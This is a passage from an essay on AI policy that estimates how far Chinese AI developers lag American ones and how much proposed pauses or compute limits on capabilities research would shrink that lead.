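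The best reply to the worry about China is that Chinese developers depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind by release date, and perhaps nine counting American companies' unreleased models. American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to close about half of that lead by training on American models' outputs. If American companies held new models back for six extra months, Chinese developers would get those outputs about six months later, and the gap might hardly change.

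This reply weakens if American companies stop the copying. Chinese developers would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would no longer slow them down as well. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%.

The rules also differ greatly in how much they would reduce a developer's lead. By the earlier estimate, a 60-day wait might delay a developer's progress by only about six days. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20% would delay it far more. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so at any given level of ability the cut would slow research to about 55% of its former pace. A year under that limit would delay progress by more than five months, which is most of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed.
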